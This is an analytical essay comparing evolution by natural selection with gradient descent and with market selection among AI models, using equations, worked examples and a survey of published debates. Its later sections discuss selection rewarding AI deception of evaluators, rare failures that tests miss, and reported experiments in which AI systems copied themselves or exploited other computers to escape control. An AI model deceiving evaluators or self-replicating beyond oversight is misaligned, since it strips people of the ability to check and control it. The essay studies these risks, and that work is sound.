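For a single trait, selection and gradient descent can follow nearly the same rule. In the standard equation that Harris (2026) reviews in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, selection changes a trait's average by its covariance with relative fitness. If fitness rises in a straight line with the trait, this becomes

change in average = variance of the trait × slope of relative fitness.

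If one more unit of a trait raises fitness by 2 per cent and the trait's variance is 4, its average rises by 0.08 units per generation. Gradient descent changes a weight by a chosen step size times the slope of the loss, so the variance corresponds to the step size. Buckman, in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*, adds that calculating the slope is far more efficient than finding it through selection.

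The advantage of a gradient step over a random one grows with the number of weights. When *n* weights change at random, typically only about 1/√*n* of the step's length lies along the best direction. With a million weights, a random step therefore gains or loses about a thousandth of what a gradient step of the same length gains.

Natural selection stops when a population runs out of variation. In populations that made too much Lac protein, a suitable mutation took hundreds of generations to arise. Mutants with broken repressors took over mixed-sugar cultures partly because mutations that break the repressor are common. Gradient descent can adjust every weight at every step, so these findings about the supply of mutations apply poorly to AI training.

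The danger of getting stuck is a closer parallel, because natural selection and training both work by making small changes to what already exists. Hubinger and colleagues point out that training can miss an excellent algorithm if all the similar ones perform badly.

*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats a network's random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as selection among them. But weights don't reproduce. Training may make a useful weight larger, but it doesn't replace the other weights with copies of it.

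### Noise in training and genetic drift

Each training batch gives only an estimate of the slope, with an error inversely proportional to the square root of the batch size. Genetic drift similarly shrinks with the square root of population size. But drift also limits how long weak selection can act, because a mutation usually disappears or spreads through the whole population before a tiny advantage can matter. A model's weights can't be lost this way, so small effects on them can keep adding up.

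Suppose the random variation between examples is 1,000 times the slope, and each batch has 1,000 examples. The error in one update is then about 32 times the slope. If the errors are independent and the slope stays the same, the slope's total effect equals the typical accumulated error after 1,000 updates and is ten times that error after 100,000. Developers can also reduce the error by using larger batches or smaller steps. The drift barrier therefore doesn't limit how finely training can tune a network, although the number of updates developers can run does.

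Noise may still favour designs that tolerate small changes. In a model that Harris reviews, types on a tall but narrow fitness peak lose many descendants to harmful mutations. With ten traits and mutations about a third as wide as the peak, the population's growth factor is only 21 per cent of its value at the top of the peak. On a peak ten times as wide, the figure is 85 per cent, so the population there outcompetes the other even if its peak is only half as high. Experiments on viruses support this prediction, which biologists call "survival of the flattest".

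Noisy updates might lead a network to similarly tolerant settings. But a developer can save the network at its best point and copy it exactly, so a finished network needs less of this tolerance than a bacterium that mutates every generation.

### A genome, a brain and a set of weights

Evolution shapes the connections in a human brain only indirectly. It selects DNA, which guides the brain's growth, and the brain then learns. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* acknowledges this in the supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, which puts the human genome at about 750 megabytes. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up 810,000 megabytes at two bytes each, roughly 1,000 times the size of the genome.

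Yudkowsky and Soares infer that evolution had to find compact solutions. Genes that make people genuinely friendly are simpler than genes that encode a complete guide to faking friendliness, whereas training can store a huge number of separate conversational patterns. They therefore don't expect AI systems to acquire human values, even if trained in a copy of our ancestors' habitat. So although evolution supports their claim that a system's goals can differ from the target of selection, they can't use it to predict which goals a network will have.

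In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes thinks the comparison matches the wrong processes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI that can learn and reason about any subject. The table sets out the two versions.

| In humans | Match according to Hubinger and colleagues | Match according to Byrnes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Training | Engineers writing the code |
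| Genome | No close match | The code for training and running the network |
| Learning during life | Search inside the trained network | Training |
| Adult behaviour | The trained network's behaviour | The trained network's behaviour |

Byrnes argues that people will design the learning algorithm of an AGI themselves, as they designed earlier learning algorithms. Automated search works well for programs that are very complicated but take little computation to run, such as image classifiers. Learning algorithms rest on fairly simple principles and take a lot of computation to test.

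Automated search has since moved closer to this kind of work. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose AI agents modify their own code, test the variants and keep the successful ones. This weakens Byrnes's argument from past practice, but the agents improve programs built around an existing language model rather than inventing a way of learning from scratch.

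In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope disputes the prediction that AI abilities will leap suddenly, as human abilities did after culture appeared. Pope assumes that a brain updates itself twice a second, or about 1.2 billion times in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one small change to the gene pool. Before culture, nearly all that learning vanished at death. If culture preserved even one part in 10,000, people would accumulate knowledge about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did. AI developers have no comparable loss to fix, because they don't discard billions of learning steps for each step of an outer process like evolution.

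Pope also argues that ancestral and modern humans are more like two separate training runs than like one trained network put in unfamiliar surroundings, because each person learns afresh.

*Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* replies that Pope's standard would rule out almost every argument from past cases, because the mechanisms never match exactly. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* calls parts of the evolutionary history misleading. Pope's argument is still strong against using human history to predict how fast AI will improve, but it is weaker against the worry about AI systems' goals, because the red-door problem can arise in a single training run.

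Much of this dispute doesn't apply to microbes. A bacterium has no brain that learns, and a mutation in a repressor gene changes its response fairly directly, as a changed weight alters a network's output. When researchers evolve *E. coli* on glucose and then test it on maltose, they also compare the same design in both environments. Pope says the human example doesn't do this. For questions about hedging and narrow tuning, bacteria are therefore a closer match to AI systems than people are.

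### Habitats, training data and unused parts

Developers choose the training data and can add rare cases on purpose, whereas a population meets only the conditions in its habitat. But variety helps only if it affects the score. In a thousand differently shaped mazes with red doors, an agent that goes to red things scores as well as one that goes to doors. If 5 per cent of the mazes instead have a blue door and a red decoy, the agent that goes to red things fails in those and averages 0.95 instead of 1. Similarly, *Pseudomonas putida* lost the ability to use xylose in a plentiful mixture of sugars but kept it in a scarce mixture, where it had to use up all the sugars.

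The unused xylose pathway slowed that bacterium's growth on glucose, but removing an unused ability from an ordinary neural network of fixed size saves no computation, because the computer multiplies by every weight whether or not it is useful. Training therefore creates no general pressure to remove the ability.

Developers can make training shrink unused weights by penalising large weights. A common penalty, weight decay, shrinks each weight slightly at every update. If it removes one part in 100,000 per update, a weight that no longer affects the loss would fall to 37 per cent of its original value after 100,000 updates.

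Networks can also lose abilities through interference, when training on a new task changes weights that an old task depends on. This resembles a mutation that speeds growth on glucose but harms growth on maltose. Trade-offs between tasks therefore occur in both cells and networks, although a fixed network has no equivalent of the way unused protein slows a cell's growth.

Hubinger and colleagues use a small model to show how variety might change what training produces. They measure the work of training in bits, where each bit halves the set of designs still under consideration. With 1,000 bits and *N* completely different tasks, training can put 1,000/*N* bits into each. Alternatively, it can build a network that does *x* bits of searching for itself on whatever task it meets. If building this ability takes *x*² bits (an invented figure), each task gets

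(1,000 − *x*²)/*N* + *x*,

which is highest at *x* = *N*/2. With 10 tasks, searching raises the total per task only from 100 bits to 102.5. With 50 tasks, it raises the total from 20 to 32.5. Narrow training should thus favour ready-made responses, and varied training a general method that works out its response at the time.

In this model, each task gets far less when there are 50 tasks than when there are 10. Real tasks usually share some structure, though, so practice on one may help with another. In yeast, similarly, most of the first beneficial mutations improved both fermentation and respiration. To measure how much breadth reduces performance in AI, researchers could train equally large networks for equally long on narrow and varied data, then compare them on the narrow task. If the broadly trained network did worse, they could repeat the test with larger networks to see whether limited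 capacity was the reason.

### Adding logarithms and adding rewards

Training and selection also differ in how they combine good and bad outcomes. Lo and Zhao consider a lineage in which a share *f* of individuals takes action A and the rest action B. In a share *p* of generations, only A succeeds, and in the others, only B does. Each successful individual leaves *m* offspring and the others leave none. The average logarithm of growth is

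ln *m* + *p* ln *f* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

This is highest at *f* = *p*. If A succeeds 90 per cent of the time, 90 per cent of the lineage should choose it.

Language models are trained to predict text using almost the same formula. Suppose word A comes next 90 per cent of the time and word B otherwise, and the model gives A a probability of *f* and B a probability of 1 − *f*. The model's log-loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next. On average this is −0.9 ln *f* − 0.1 ln(1 − *f*), which is lowest at *f* = 0.9.

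In reinforcement learning, the usual aim is to maximize expected reward. If an agent earns 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one, its average reward is 0.9*f* + 0.1(1 − *f*), which is highest at *f* = 1. The table uses *m* = 2 for the lineage.

| Share or probability of A | Lineage growth per generation | Log-loss (lower is better) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
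| 80 per cent | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| 90 per cent | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| 99 per cent | 0.22 | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| 100 per cent | Extinction | Infinite | 0.90 |

Lo and Zhao prove that the growth lost by choosing the wrong *f* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. This divergence is also the extra log-loss from predicting with the wrong probabilities. At *f* = 0.99, the lost growth is 0.14 per generation. After 100 typical generations, a lineage with *f* = 0.99 would be nearly two million times smaller than one with *f* = 0.9.

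The argument for bet hedging therefore applies well to prediction by log-loss, but not to ordinary reward training, which doesn't penalize variance. A policy that earns 12 half the time and nothing otherwise averages 6, so training for expected reward favors it over one that always earns 5. A lineage whose growth factor each generation was equally likely to be 12 or 0, the same for every member, would soon go extinct.

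An infinite log-loss doesn't destroy a network, and developers can correct the mistake with further training. Reward training can account for ruin if failure ends a task and forfeits later rewards, but it weighs that loss only by its probability. Developers who want an agent to avoid rare disasters can add a penalty for them or reward the logarithm of the outcome. For a cell population, this sensitivity to disaster isn't optional, because growth multiplies from one generation to the next.

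### Selection among finished models

After training, developers and buyers decide which networks to copy, adapt or abandon, which is closer to natural selection than gradient descent is. Hendrycks applies three conditions from the geneticist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some types spread faster than others. AI systems can meet all three without literally reproducing, because companies adapt them to different uses, reuse successful designs and data, and imitate popular products. Web browsers evolved similarly. Users left Internet Explorer for rivals such as Chrome, and Microsoft's current browser, Edge, uses the same underlying technology as Chrome.

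Hendrycks concludes that competition will favour "selfish" AI systems, meaning ones that spread at people's expense, whether or not they intend to. But domesticated species such as crops and dogs also meet Lewontin's conditions. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich compare current AI development to domestication, because people choose which systems spread and mostly prefer helpful and obedient ones. They agree that AI could become dangerous if it "goes feral" and reproduces without human control.

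In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels similarly distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment. But they find domestication less reassuring, because farmers breed animals for traits such as milk production, which hardly affect how easy the animals are to control, while developers select AI for cognitive ability, which could make it harder to control.

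Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, answers that chess programs now play far better than people and are no harder to control. Chess programs are a weak precedent, because they can act only on a board. The Darwin Gödel Machine supports Boudry's argument better. People set the coding tests that determine which of its agents produce offspring, so it is still a form of breeding.

Breeding can go wrong when the test misses something important. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues argue that people will have to judge complex AI systems by their behaviour, which may not reveal rare failures. If a dangerous failure occurs once in 100,000 uses, a test of 10,000 uses has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, but a million uses would produce about ten failures. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that judging systems by their behaviour carries some risk but notes that breeders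 judged animals this way for millennia.

Deception makes the test less reliable. In Harris's model, AI systems design their successors and people decide which ones get computing resources. Selection then favours both real ability and deception if each raises an evaluator's score. A system with 6 points of real value and 3 of deception would score 9 and beat an honest system with 8. Lo and Zhao find that if the evaluation has the wrong target, generating more variants only brings a system to that target faster.

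Boudry replies that deception has so far hurt an AI system's prospects because laboratories retrain systems to remove it, but this works only for deception they detect. Harris suggests using objective tests instead of human judgement, but these can also reward the wrong thing. The reward for reaching doors was objective, yet it couldn't distinguish doors from red things. Microbes likewise adapt to the transfer schedule researchers actually use, regardless of what they meant to select for. This problem can arise in both gradient descent and selection among finished models.

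Hedging applies less well to the market. In Harris's model, long-run success depends on the product of average fitness across generations, so a generation in which every copy fails ends the lineage. Copies of one AI model share its flaws and might well fail together. But a company can store an old model and bring it back, as Lenski's laboratory does with frozen bacteria, so such a failure need not be permanent. Harris also proves that if fitness is bounded and every system has at least some fixed chance of starting a line of faithful copies, fitness approaches the highest value it can reach, so exact copying helps a population settle on whatever scores best under the current rules.

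These safeguards depend on people controlling the copying. Müller and colleagues cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They say this isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry thinks they overstate how close this is to happening, and expects defenders to contain systems that escape human control much as they contain computer viruses. Still, both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and agree that imperfect attempts to remove them would favour the ones best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria.

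Rana and Singh (2026) point out in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators can't apply the distinction between breeding and an open ecosystem until it can be measured. They propose assessing the whole system around a model for its capacity to evolve, as well as testing what the model can do.
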